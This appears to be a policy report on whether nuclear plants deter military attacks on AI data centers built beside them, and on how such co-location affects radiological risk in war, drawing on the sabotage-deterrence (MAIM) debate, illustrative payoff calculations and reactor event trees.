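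Keeping military computing away from people can also lead to placing it near nuclear sites. In Ypsilanti, a Michigan township of about 20,000 people, the University of Michigan plans a $1.25 billion data center that will do nuclear weapons research for Los Alamos National Laboratory. The township's lawyer said the project put a "big bulls-eye target" on the whole community, according to Developments Today's *A Township Painted With a Bulls-Eye*. A remote federal site would address that complaint, but many of the government's remote sites already hold nuclear material, and some may soon have new reactors. A gas-powered military data center far from both towns and reactors would fit Articles 56(5) and 58 better than one in Ypsilanti or at a remote nuclear site.

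## Does nuclear power deter attacks on AI data centers?

A nuclear plant probably deters some attacks on a data center beside it, mainly large or inaccurate attacks by a neighbor that could suffer from the fallout. It does much less to deter an attacker that has precise weapons, is far away, or believes that a rival's AI threatens its survival. Nobody appears to have directly argued in print that a reactor protects nearby compute. The closest arguments come from studies of reactors in war that were written long before technology companies wanted to build beside them.

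### Why an attacker might hold back

An attacker cannot control where a radioactive plume goes, so it could harm its own troops and civilians. For *Nuclear Facilities as Targets of Military Attack*, Dolzikova (2025) interviewed more than 30 specialists, and the military and defense experts among them repeatedly named this danger as a major reason not to use force near a nuclear site. An army that wants to hold the ground afterward would also be contaminating land it wants to keep. Sokolski, writing for the US Army War College, adds that striking nuclear plants can defeat the attacker's own war aims.

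The wind may also carry radioactive material into a country that has stayed out of the war. In June 2023, US senators from both parties proposed that any attack on a nuclear facility that spread radiation to NATO territory should trigger the alliance's mutual defense clause. The Senate never adopted their resolution, and Dolzikova calls the credibility of such a threat debatable, but an attacker would still have to consider the risk of a NATO response.

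An attacker would also risk condemnation and retaliation. Most of the experts Dolzikova asked believed that there is some restraint on attacks that release radiation, perhaps even a conditional taboo, though a weaker one than the taboo on nuclear weapons. In 2023, RUSI advised governments to warn Russia that a deliberate radiological incident would bring a massive response to limit the damage and more support for Ukraine's war effort.

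Deterrence by retaliation can fail if the attacker doubts that the defender will retaliate, but a badly damaged reactor releases radiation whatever anyone decides. The attacker also can't be sure of avoiding that damage. Chester Cooper, an American energy analyst, wrote in *Foreign Policy* in 1978 that "no national leader could be confident" that an attack would spare the sensitive parts of a plant. He thought nuclear power might therefore improve relations between countries, much as the fear of mutual destruction restrains nuclear-armed countries.

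Cooper's reasoning doesn't quite support the claim about data centers, though. He argued that a country's reactors make it more vulnerable, because an enemy's ordinary bombs could now cause fallout there. This gives the plant's owner, rather than its enemies, a new reason for caution. If both sides have reactors, as India and Pakistan do, both have that reason. But a country that builds a data center campus beside its own reactor mainly gives itself more to lose.

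Bennett Ramberg, who wrote a book on the subject in 1984, suggested, according to Dolzikova, that a state could place stores of spent fuel along a likely invasion route as part of its defense. This would do much less to deter a drone attack on a data center, because the attacker wouldn't have to cross that ground and then live on it, as an invading army would.

### Hitting the data center and missing the reactor

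A nearby reactor may not deter an attack, because an attacker can destroy a data center without hitting the reactor. Data halls are wide buildings with light walls and fragile contents. When drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, the company reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Weapons of that size hitting a data center would be unlikely to breach a reactor's containment several hundred meters away.

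An attack on the data center could still endanger the reactor. A reactor depends on power lines, pumps and generators outside the containment, and some of this equipment may be closer to the data center than the reactor is. Dolzikova expects militaries to treat attacks on such support systems as the safer option, which she considers a mistake. An attacker who makes this mistake would have little fear of a radioactive release, even though the attack could cause one.

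### When an attack pays

The disagreement becomes clearer as a calculation. An attack pays when:

V × p > C + q × R

V is what the attacker gains if the attack works, and p is the chance that it works. C is the attacker's ordinary losses, including weapons and losses from expected retaliation. q is the attacker's estimate of the chance of a radioactive release, and R is the harm a release would do to the attacker, including fallout at home, lost allies and any extra retaliation.

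Without a reactor nearby, q is zero and the attack is worthwhile whenever V × p is greater than C. The reactor changes the decision only if the expected net gain without it, V × p − C, is positive but no larger than q × R. The smallest perceived chance of a release that deters the attack is therefore (V × p − C) / R.

The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units, and describe no real country or group.

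| | Neighboring state | Distant great power | Proxy group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from success, V | 100 | 200 | 20 |
| Chance of success, p | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Expected gain, V × p | 60 | 100 | 6 |
| Ordinary cost, C | 30 | 60 | 2 |
| Perceived chance of a release, q | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Cost of a release to the attacker, R | 2,000 | 500 | 40 |
| Total expected cost, C + q × R | 70 | 70 | 4 |
| Does the attack pay without a reactor nearby? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
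| Does it pay beside a reactor? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest q that deters | 1.5% | 8% | 10% |

The reactor deters only the neighboring state, because the fallout could land on its own people. The distant great power would face condemnation and perhaps retaliation, but little or no contamination. If the target belonged to another nuclear-armed state, C might be 500 instead of 60, and the great power would hold back with or without a reactor.

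The proxy group has a less accurate weapon, so q is higher, but it has little territory or reputation to lose. Its sponsor may have much more to lose and may restrain it. A group that wanted a release would have a negative R. With R at −40, its total cost would fall from 2 to zero, and the reactor would make the attack more attractive.

Precise weapons easily remove the deterrent. If the neighboring state believes that a small drone cuts the chance of a radioactive release from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, its expected cost falls to 40 and the attack becomes worthwhile again. But ten such strikes carry a combined chance of about 4.9 percent, which adds 98 to the expected cost, more than the expected gain. A reactor may therefore give more protection to a large campus that an enemy could disable only with repeated attacks than to a single building.

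No real leader has a reliable figure for q. The neighbor would attack if it estimated q at 1 percent but hold back at 2 percent, so an outsider could hardly predict the decision. Fear of radiation might raise the estimate, but people planning an attack tend to be confident in their own weapons, which would lower it.

Air defenses around a plant would also change the calculation, by lowering p and raising C. The Emirates stopped two of the three drones that flew toward Barakah. But air defenses work just as well around a data center with no reactor, so the protection they provide doesn't come from the reactor.

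### Is the plant the more tempting target?

A nuclear plant can be a target in its own right. Salon's *AI data center push is fueling new nuclear threat* (2026), a commentary published days after the Barakah strike, warned that in a conflict zone civilian power infrastructure can become "a military asset, a hostage or a weapon." Dolzikova gives examples of each. When Russia captured Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine lost 5,700 MW in less than a day, nearly a quarter of the generating capacity it had lost by the summer of 2024. In 2020, Azerbaijan's defense ministry warned Armenia that Azerbaijani missiles could hit the Metsamor nuclear plant. Russian plans for a possible war with Japan and South Korea also included nuclear energy sites as targets.

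Putting an AI data center next to a nuclear plant could give an attacker more to gain by striking the plant, while making the data center riskier to attack. Taking a 2,500 MW plant off the grid already hurts an enemy's economy, and if a large data center draws its power from the same equipment, the attacker may expect to stop the computing as well. Which effect is larger depends on how much the data center relies on the plant.

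A cyberattack on a data center could also disrupt the reactor that supplies it. Shahid Mahdi, in an opinion piece for RTO Insider, a trade publication on electricity markets, asked whether a reactor would have to disconnect if ransomware hit the data center beside it. Mahdi compared this to the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which shut down a major American fuel pipeline after ransomware infected its business computers. The comparison is loose, because a reactor's safety systems don't run on a customer's network. But suddenly losing hundreds of megawatts of demand could still disturb the plant, and operators might shut it down until they understood the cause.

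### What happens to a data center when its plant stops

Most data centers can run for a while without outside power. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* describes the usual backup equipment, which consists of uninterruptible power supplies and industrial-scale generators. The uninterruptible supplies are batteries that typically run the servers for about 5 to 15 minutes. The diesel generators usually start within about a minute, and many sites store enough fuel for a day or two.

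A campus of the size Amazon plans at Susquehanna would be hard to run on diesel for much longer. Large diesel generators burn about a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour. At 960 MW, that is 240,000 liters, or about 200 tonnes, an hour. A delivery of 100 tonnes, the amount that recently reached Zaporizhzhia, would last half an hour. A day's fuel would fill nearly 200 large tanker trucks, at a time when the army, hospitals and the nuclear plant itself might need diesel too. A company may also install generators for only part of an AI campus, since training can stop and start again.

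After that, survival depends on the grid. The American Nuclear Society's *How can nuclear energy support the rising energy demand from data centers?* also describes an "islanded" arrangement, with no grid connection.

| Arrangement | What happens if only the reactor stops |
|---|---|
| Contract for power over the grid | Other power stations supply the data center |
| Beside the plant, full grid service | The data center stays on if the shared lines and switchyard still work |
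| Behind the meter, limited grid service | The data center runs only as much as its grid contract and generators allow |
| Islanded | Batteries and generators, then nothing |

Buying less grid service saves a co-located campus money in peacetime but makes it more vulnerable in war. A 900 MW campus with 100 MW of firm grid service would have to switch off most of its chips soon after the reactor stopped. Even a campus with full service would lose power if damage to the switchyard cut both the plant and the data center off from the grid.

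The outage could last two days, as after Ukraine's grid failure in November 2022, or years, as at Zaporizhzhia.

A power cut that interrupts the training of an AI model may not destroy much work. Developers regularly save a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, and can resume from the last one. If a cluster of 100,000 chips stops 30 minutes after a save, the developer loses 50,000 chip-hours of work, plus the time the chips sit idle. The developer can also continue training at another site if it has one with enough free chips. Other data centers can take over much of the work of answering users, though perhaps more slowly.

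Physical damage to a data center lasts far longer than a loss of power. In September 2026, Amazon concluded that it could not recover data held only at two of the Gulf sites, although most customers had rebuilt their operations elsewhere from copies, the Council on Foreign Relations reported. Customers can restore data from copies, but destroyed chips have to be replaced. An enemy who wants to set back AI for more than a few weeks therefore has more to gain from hitting the data center than from stopping the plant. That is somewhat reassuring about the plant's safety, but the campus remains the natural target.

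### The debate on sabotage of AI projects

The most developed argument about attacks on AI compute comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. The paper argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, could dominate all others. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close, first with covert action and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps with strikes on data centers. Knowing this, states would hold back from seeking sole control. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

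The name recalls Cold War mutual assured destruction, but the logic differs. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that sabotage would come before the dangerous event, not in retaliation for it, and could work even if nobody identified the saboteur. Their main proposed red line is "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems conduct AI research with no human involvement.

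Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that a missile launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually and partly out of sight, so a rival would struggle to say which step went too far. A strike might also achieve little, because the developer could move training to another site, and the attacker would risk a war. In 2018, the US government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

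Other critics doubt that the threat would change anyone's behavior. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it has little reason to stop. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a similar objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025) and thinks that a recursion could take only days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether states could monitor each other's progress reliably enough.

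Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have an intelligence recursion taking months to years, and that vague red lines can still deter. For example, nobody knows exactly which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a military response, and nobody has taken the grid down. They also argue that a state would spend heavily to protect its project from sabotage, which would slow the project even if no attack came.

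This reply is fair, but the danger of escalation remains. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the arrangement needs security strong enough to keep AI models from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival states to see and sabotage each other's work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if security became good enough to stop covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

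Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the argument into steps and gives a probability for each, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads and China is the saboteur:

- China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless: about 70 percent.
- If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months: about 60 percent.
- If so, the United States backs down: about 60 percent.

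Multiplied together, these estimates come to about 25 percent. They are one analyst's judgments, and small changes in them move the result a lot. If each step were 10 percentage points more likely, the result would be 39 percent. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), another RAND work, Frelinger and Mueller prefer not to depend on any such forecast. They recommend that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter hostile ones, whoever is ahead.

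### What the debate implies for building beside a reactor

Delaney mentions damage to grid connections and missile strikes on grid infrastructure as possible forms of sabotage, but does not discuss reactors next to data centers. The essays by Hendrycks and Khoja and by Wildeford and Delaney don't cover power supply.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building large data centers in remote areas, like missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger cities. Delaney suggests the same for anyone who favors mutual sabotage over an American race, and adds that the sites should be separate from critical military or civilian infrastructure, to save lives and lower the risk of escalation. A data center next to a nuclear plant may be remote, but it is not separate from critical infrastructure.

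A reactor that actually shielded compute would be a problem for supporters of mutual sabotage, because their arrangement needs each side to be able to stop the other's project with limited force. Hendrycks and Khoja also advise against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could take for a drastic escalation, and a rival might well see a superintelligence project beside a reactor that way. Supporters of an American race have no strong reason to want the reactor either. Delaney suggests they rely on hardened data centers, training spread over several sites, and a credible threat of severe retaliation.

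The calculation supports the same conclusion. Suppose the distant great power in the table came to believe that the project threatened its survival, and V rose from 200 to 2,000. Its expected gain would be 1,000 against an ordinary cost of 60. The difference, 940, is larger than R, so the reactor would not deter an attack even if a release were certain. A reactor is therefore weakest as a deterrent against the kind of attacker that worries these authors most, unless that attacker would also suffer the fallout.

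Nuclear power could still affect how a state attacks. A cyberattack on the data center carries much less risk of a radioactive release than a missile does, so a great power with both options would have one more reason to try the cyberattack first.

### Restraint and its limits since 2022

Ukraine's choice of drones over artillery at Zaporizhzhia is the best evidence that a reactor can restrain an attacker. In the calculation, Ukraine reduced q instead of giving up V. Russia's army was less careful, and Dolzikova points out that it advanced on both Zaporizhzhia and Chernobyl despite the risks.

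Fear of a radioactive release did not prevent strikes 350 meters from a working reactor at Bushehr, although nobody has established what the attackers were aiming at. At Barakah, the plant itself seems to have been the target. Whoever launched the drones there either thought a release was unlikely or did not expect to suffer much from one, which would fit a proxy group better than a neighboring government.

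Balakovo is the only one of these cases in which the target was a data center, and the reactors were probably too far away to matter much to a planner using drones. Ukraine may also have spared Rosenergoatom's data center near the Kalinin nuclear plant because of the reactors. That data center was not among the four Russian sites that Ukraine hit between October 8 and 14, but it was built for general hosting, and Yandex's supercomputers were better targets for anyone who wanted to hurt Russian AI. The absence of an attack on one site in one week is also very weak evidence that nuclear plants deter attacks.

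Events in the Gulf do not yet show whether nuclear power deters attacks on AI data centers. Iran has explicitly threatened the AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and its security chief warned in October 2026 that data centers would be targets if the fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The plan to draw some of the campus's power from the Barakah nuclear plant evidently did not stop the threats, but there was little reason to expect it to, since the plant is some 200 km away.

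Any such record is also incomplete, because attacks that planners considered and rejected usually leave no trace. Sound evidence would require either the planners' records or many data centers beside reactors to compare with similar ones elsewhere. Neither is publicly available. The record does rule out the strong version of the claim, that nobody would dare attack. Sokolski (2025), in *When Nuclear Plants Become Military Targets*, warns that in wars it is the military, not safety engineers, "who call the shots."

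### Using people's exposure as protection

If a nuclear plant did deter attacks on a data center, it would be because attackers feared the consequences of harming people who live near the reactor or downwind of it. The law of war forbids using civilians to shield military objectives. A commercial data center is normally a civilian object, so the ban doesn't strictly apply, but the moral objection still holds because residents would bear a risk to protect a company's chips without having been asked.

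A defender of the idea could answer that nuclear deterrence has put whole populations at risk for decades, and that many people accept this because it may have prevented wars. They could add that if the reactors deter an attack, nobody gets hurt, and that most of the reactors were already there. Susquehanna's neighbors have lived beside its two reactors since the 1980s, and Amazon's arrival did not bring them any closer to a reactor.

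The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak on one point. A country that relies on nuclear deterrence means to protect the same population that it puts at risk, whereas a reactor beside a data center would mainly protect the data center, whose owners and customers mostly live elsewhere. For existing reactors, the argument holds only if the data center doesn't make an attack more likely. If it does, the danger of attack adds to the risks that the neighbors already bear. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that host communities get limited direct economic benefits and will refuse new nuclear projects if they must carry all the risks.

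Relying on this deterrent also creates a practical problem, because anything that makes the reactor safer lowers q × R and so weakens the deterrent. Stronger containment, cooling that works without electricity and a good evacuation plan would all reduce the harm that an attacker has to fear. An owner who relied on the deterrent would therefore have a reason to neglect these measures. No technology company appears to have given protection from attack as a reason for building beside a reactor.

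## Does co-location raise the radiological risk of a war?

Co-location probably raises the risk of a radiation release in a war. A data center beside a reactor gives an enemy another reason to attack the area, and it connects a very large customer to the plant's electrical equipment. The increase is probably small, and it matters most for a plant that an enemy would otherwise leave alone. Nobody has published an estimate of the increase.

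A fair estimate would subtract the risk that the plant carries without the data center. *A Conceptual Risk Assessment Framework for Nuclear Power Plants* (Marchetti and Groth, 2026) proposes doing this with core damage frequency, the expected number of times per year that a reactor's fuel suffers serious damage. The method traces failures at the data center through to the reactor. Marchetti and Groth have not yet estimated the numbers, and they cover breakdowns and cyberattacks but not missiles or drones.

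Much of the radiological risk at a nuclear plant in a country at war exists with or without a data center. The plant already faces attacks on the grid, diesel shortages and possibly occupation, all of which Ukraine's plants have experienced without an AI campus next door. Co-location adds only the risk from raids that would not otherwise have happened and the extra harm a raid does because the two sites are close together or connected.

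### How a data center adds to the danger

The simplest added danger is that a weapon aimed at the data center could miss and hit the plant. Jamming can send a drone off course, and air defenses can bring one down almost anywhere. The risk to the plant falls quickly with distance from the data center. According to *Advanced Nuclear Technology* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for power companies, a behind-the-meter link is practical up to about 5 miles (8 km). A data center that far away would put the reactor at much less risk from stray weapons than one at the plant's fence.

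A raid can also damage electrical equipment that both sites use. *Preliminary Analysis of Nuclear-Powered Data Center Scenarios* (Stauff, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US Energy Department, describes several ways to connect a reactor and a campus. In one, the two share a substation. In another, the reactor has only a small grid connection of its own and relies on the campus's much larger one as a backup. In that arrangement, damage to the campus's connection would remove one of the reactor's sources of off-site power.

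US rules limit this danger by requiring reactors that rely on pumps for emergency cooling to have at least two physically independent grid connections, so losing one should not cut off their off-site power. Reactors that can cool themselves without pumps, such as the two newest at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, need only one. Stauff and colleagues also suggest sharing cooling towers or using the plant's steam to run the data center's chillers. That would save energy, but Marchetti and Groth count shared cooling among the new hazards because a failure at the plant or the data center could spread to the other.

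A raid on the data center could also keep the plant's next shift from getting to work, or occupy the local fire brigade when the plant needs it. Stauff and colleagues estimate that a co-located project of about 1,000 MW can create nearly 1,700 permanent jobs. In a nuclear emergency, many of those workers would need to shelter or evacuate, possibly on the same roads as the plant's relief crews.

### What a sudden loss of load does to a reactor

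If a power plant suddenly loses a large part of its load, the electricity its customers are drawing, the turbine starts to speed up, and valves cut its steam supply to protect it. The reactor is still producing heat, so temperature and pressure rise in the cooling system. Other valves send the surplus steam straight to the condenser, which turns it back into water, while the control rods reduce the reactor's power. If the rods and valves can't keep up, the protection system automatically shuts the reactor down, which engineers call a trip.

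A trip is safe in itself, and designers allow for a certain number over a plant's life. But after a trip, the plant no longer generates its own electricity and must get it from the grid or its diesel generators.

How much load a reactor can lose without tripping depends on its design. EPRI cites training material from the reactor maker Westinghouse that puts the limit at 50 percent, while EPRI's own requirements for newer designs call for surviving a 100 percent loss. If a 960 MW campus took all its power from one 1,250 MW reactor, losing the campus would remove 77 percent of the reactor's load, well over the Westinghouse limit. If two such reactors shared the campus equally, each would lose 38 percent.

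This matters less if the surplus can flow to the public grid. EPRI warns that with a behind-the-meter connection, the loss "may not be buffered by the rest of the grid," so a trip is more likely than with an ordinary grid customer.

Data centers sometimes disconnect suddenly without being attacked. On July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure put a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia out of service. Data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to their own backup power, which raised the voltage on the grid and led more of them to disconnect. PJM put the total at about 3,800 MW, roughly the output of three or four large reactors, and called it the largest such event in its history. Its operators rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes, and the grid suffered no significant harm. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) reported that frequency jumped across the whole eastern grid and took longer than usual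 to settle.

An earlier case shows why a war could make such events more common. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, investigated the loss of about 1,500 MW of data center load in July 2024. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains that a failed part on one power line caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Many data centers count such disturbances and typically switch to backup power after three within a minute. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third disturbance and stayed off the grid for hours. Repeated strikes on power lines could easily produce the same pattern over a wider area.

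But losing data centers could sometimes help the grid. When attacks destroy power stations, the grid's frequency falls, and such a fall disconnected Ukraine's reactors in November 2022. Data centers that disconnect at that moment reduce the power shortage. EPRI also notes that a large behind-the-meter customer might keep a reactor running after the plant loses the grid, because the customer could still use its power.

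Grid companies are not yet well prepared. In May 2026, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) found that most lacked adequate procedures and called on them to take urgent action on data centers, including those with co-located generation. PJM does not expect binding rules on how large a disturbance data centers must ride out until 2027.

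In peacetime, an extra trip adds little risk. *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (Johnson and Ma, 2024), a study of US plants for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), found that about 0.19 percent of trips lead to a loss of off-site power. An older NRC study (Eide, Gentillon and colleagues, 2005) put the figure at 0.53 percent for 1997 to 2004. A running US reactor loses off-site power for any reason about 0.0236 times a year, or once in 42 years. At the 2024 study's rate, one extra trip a year would add 0.0019, an increase of 8 percent. The increase would probably be larger on a grid already weakened by attacks, which would be less able to withstand the loss of a big reactor.

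### An event tree for one raid

Safety engineers use event trees to estimate how likely an accident is, listing the failures that must happen in sequence and multiplying their probabilities. For a running reactor, the indirect path to melted fuel has three main steps: a raid cuts all off-site power, the emergency diesel generators fail, and nobody restores power before the fuel overheats.

Only the third step has good published figures. Johnson and Ma fitted curves to the time US plants took to restore off-site power between 1997 and 2023.

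| Cause of the outage | Still out after 4 hours | After 8 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault on the wider grid | 22% | 10% | 2% |
| Fault in the switchyard | 27% | 15% | 5% |
| Weather | 59% | 45% | 25% |

Weather is the closest match to an air raid because a storm can also break equipment in several places at once. The example below allows eight hours to restore power, which is the longest that US plants typically have to withstand a station blackout.

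The chance that a raid cuts off-site power and the chance that all the generators fail are both assumptions. US peacetime records are little help in estimating the chance of losing off-site power. American reactors in shutdown lost it about 0.1 times a year, while Zaporizhzhia, whose reactors were also shut down, has lost it about six times a year.

With middle values of 10 percent, 1 percent and 45 percent, the chance that one raid leads to melted fuel is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.45, which is 0.045 percent, or about 1 in 2,200. The next table changes the value for one step at a time and keeps the other two at their middle values.

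| Step | Low, middle and high values | Result with the low value | Result with the high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raid cuts all off-site power | 1%, 10%, 50% (assumed) | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 440 |
| All the generators fail | 0.1%, 1%, 10% (assumed) | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 220 |
| Power is not back within 8 hours | 10%, 45% (US records), 100% (assumed) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The result ranges from 1 in a million with all three steps at their low values to 1 in 20 with all three at their high values, so the tree can't give a reliable figure for the danger. Better information about the generators would help most, because plausible values for them change the result a hundredfold.

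The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but a longer outage gives the generators more chances to break down or run out of fuel. If a plant has a 0.5 percent chance of losing all its generators on any given day, the chance of this happening is 8.6 percent over 18 days, the length of Zaporizhzhia's outage in August and September 2026, and 14 percent over 30 days.

The longer an outage has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. By Johnson and Ma's figures, a weather outage has a 45 percent chance of lasting eight hours, but one that has already lasted 16 hours has a 78 percent chance of lasting another eight. If the generators fail late in an outage, off-site power is therefore less likely to return in time, although the fuel will have cooled somewhat by then. How quickly repair crews and diesel can reach the plant may have the most influence on the outcome.

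A large release is even less likely than melted fuel, because fuel can melt without one, as it did at Three Mile Island. The tree also leaves out a direct hit on a building that holds fuel.

### With and without the data center

The next example compares a plant on its own with the same plant after a data center is built nearby. All the numbers are assumptions. With or without the data center, the enemy attacks the plant's power supply twice a year, and each attack has a 30 percent chance of cutting it off. The data center attracts three more raids a year, which are much less likely to cut the plant's power because they aren't aimed at its power supply.

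| | Plant alone | Data center at the fence | Data center 5 km away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected power losses from attacks on the plant's supply | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Raids on the data center | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Chance that each cuts the plant's power | none | 5% | 0.5% |
| Expected power losses in total | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.615 |
| Chance of melted fuel in a year | 0.27% | 0.34% | 0.28% |

The last row uses the middle values for the generators and for restoring power. The data center at the fence raises the danger by a quarter, and the one 5 km away raises it by 2.5 percent. The nearer data center would add the same amount, about 0.07 percentage points, even if the enemy had no interest in the plant, and that would then be the entire danger from raids.

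The risk that co-location adds at a particular plant depends most on whether an enemy would attack the plant's power supply even without the data center. A plant that supplies a large share of a country's electricity probably can't avoid such an attack. An enemy might have no interest in a small reactor built only to run one campus if the campus weren't there.

### How bad a release could be

The NRC has modeled severe accidents in detail, but not acts of war. Its *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses* (2012) examined two American plants, mostly in station blackouts caused by a severe earthquake. If crews used the available emergency equipment, they could prevent the fuel from melting or delay and reduce the release of radioactive material. If they did not, the release usually began between about eight hours and two days into the accident. In one case, heat also burst a tube, which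 let radioactive material bypass the containment, and the release began after about three and a half hours. The study found almost no risk of early deaths from radiation and a very small added risk of cancer for any one person.

The NRC's results depend heavily on evacuation. The study assumed that nearly everyone close to the plant would leave, and most releases started slowly enough to give them time. In a war, roads may be closed, people may be sheltering from air raids, and local authorities may not be in control. Most releases should still start slowly if a reactor loses power, but not if a weapon breaks it open.

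Spent fuel fires could be far worse. In 2014 the NRC published a study of how a severe earthquake would affect the spent fuel pool at an American plant. It estimated that such an earthquake would cause a release about once in 10 million years or less often. But if the pool was densely packed and nobody managed to add water, a fire could displace millions of people for a long time. In *Science* in 2017, Edwin Lyman, Michael Schoeppner and Frank von Hippel estimated that a fire at one plant in Pennsylvania would displace about 8 million people on average. Both displacement estimates assume that the pool is damaged and crews fail to refill it. The NRC's probability is low because such earthquakes are rare, so it can't be used to estimate how often an enemy might damage a pool.

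A war game by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), the research group that Sokolski heads, explored the political effects of an attack on the Kori plant in South Korea. In the game, which is set in 2026, China encourages North Korea to create a diversion to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. Sympathizers inside South Korea then attack the plant and its spent fuel pools with drones. Millions of people have to leave southern South Korea and western Japan. The United States strikes North Korea without consulting its allies, and South Korea and Japan then refuse to help it defend Taiwan.

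The game's designers assumed that the attack would succeed and cause a huge release, so the result is not evidence that drones could do this. It is more useful as a warning about how allies might behave after a release. The game includes no data center, and the attackers choose the plant because a release would cause panic, so an AI campus next door would hardly have changed their choice.

### The case that the added risk is small

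The best argument that co-location adds little risk is that enemies already attack nuclear plants as sources of power. Dolzikova notes that the military doctrines of NATO, Russia and China all include targeting an enemy's energy supply. Russia attacked Ukraine's grid and seized Zaporizhzhia without a data center to attract it. Most technology companies buy nuclear power over the grid, often from plants hundreds of kilometers away, and those contracts create none of the added paths described above.

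The record of attacks is also reassuring. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation lists attacks on nuclear sites from 1980 to 2014 and reports that none caused a significant radioactive release. Most of the reactors attacked were unfinished. Israel destroyed one in Syria in 2007 shortly before it was due to start, and the rockets Hamas fired at Israel's working Dimona reactor in 2014 did no damage. None of the attacks since 2022 has caused a large release either, although several cut off-site power to plants with hot fuel.

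This record is too short to prove much. Military attacks have left working plants on diesel generators five times, four of them in Ukraine and one at Barakah. Even if each such loss of power had a 10 percent chance of ending in melted fuel, which is far higher than most engineers would accept, the chance of getting through all five without melted fuel would be 59 percent. Zaporizhzhia's 28 losses of power add less evidence than they seem to, because its fuel has been cooling for years.

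The five cases show that backup generators start reliably when a raid cuts the power, but all of those outages ended within about two days. No enemy has yet attacked a large campus wired directly to a reactor, so there is no direct evidence about the paths that co-location adds. The argument that plants would be targets anyway is stronger, but it applies to countries whose grids an enemy wants to destroy. It is weaker for a limited attack on AI, where the enemy might want to hit one campus and leave the rest of the country alone.

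### Could an attack on a reactor lead to nuclear war?

No nuclear-armed state appears to have promised a nuclear response to an attack on a reactor, but several have left themselves room for one. Russia came closest in November 2024, when it revised its nuclear doctrine. The dangers that its nuclear forces exist to deter now include attacks on environmentally hazardous sites that could cause a catastrophe, a description that fits nuclear power plants. Such attacks are not among the doctrine's separate conditions for using nuclear weapons. However, *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine* (Kaushal and Dolzikova, 2025) emphasizes Russia's flexibility in using these weapons, so the omission offers little assurance that Russia would not use them in response to such an attack.

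Russia has been more restrained than its doctrine might suggest. Drones damaged equipment at the Kursk plant in 2025 and 2026, and Russia responded with complaints and warnings. But neither attack caused a radioactive release.

North Korea's 2022 nuclear law allows the use of nuclear weapons after a devastating attack on important strategic sites, which could include its reactors. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that extreme circumstances justifying nuclear use could include major non-nuclear attacks on civilians or infrastructure in the United States or allied countries. A large release from an American reactor could arguably qualify, though the review did not mention reactors. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. India has made a similar promise, with an exception for chemical and biological attacks.

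Dolzikova suggests a different route to escalation, in which a state might threaten to cause a radioactive release as a "half-step" between conventional and nuclear weapons, even though a release and a nuclear weapon have very different effects. NPEC explored this in a second war game, in which Russia invades Ukraine again in 2037 and attacks nuclear plants in Ukraine and NATO countries to show that it is willing to "go nuclear." Radioactive material drifts into NATO territory. The other members want to invoke the alliance's mutual defense clause, but the United States opposes it.

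NATO eventually invokes the clause, mainly to stop Poland from joining a Ukrainian strike on a Russian bomber base. Poland holds back, but Ukraine attacks, and the United States, NATO and Russia all raise their nuclear alert levels. As in the Kori game, the scenario assumed a release and the players responded to it, so the game is better evidence of confusion inside an alliance than of the odds of nuclear war.

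A data center beside the reactor would make an attacker's intentions harder to judge. If a raid leaves the reactor relying on backup diesel generators, the government can't easily tell whether the enemy was aiming at the data center or the plant, and it may have to decide how to respond before investigators find out. An attacker that wanted only to delay a rival's AI could then face the same response as if it had attacked the reactor on purpose.

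## What would make such sites safer in war?

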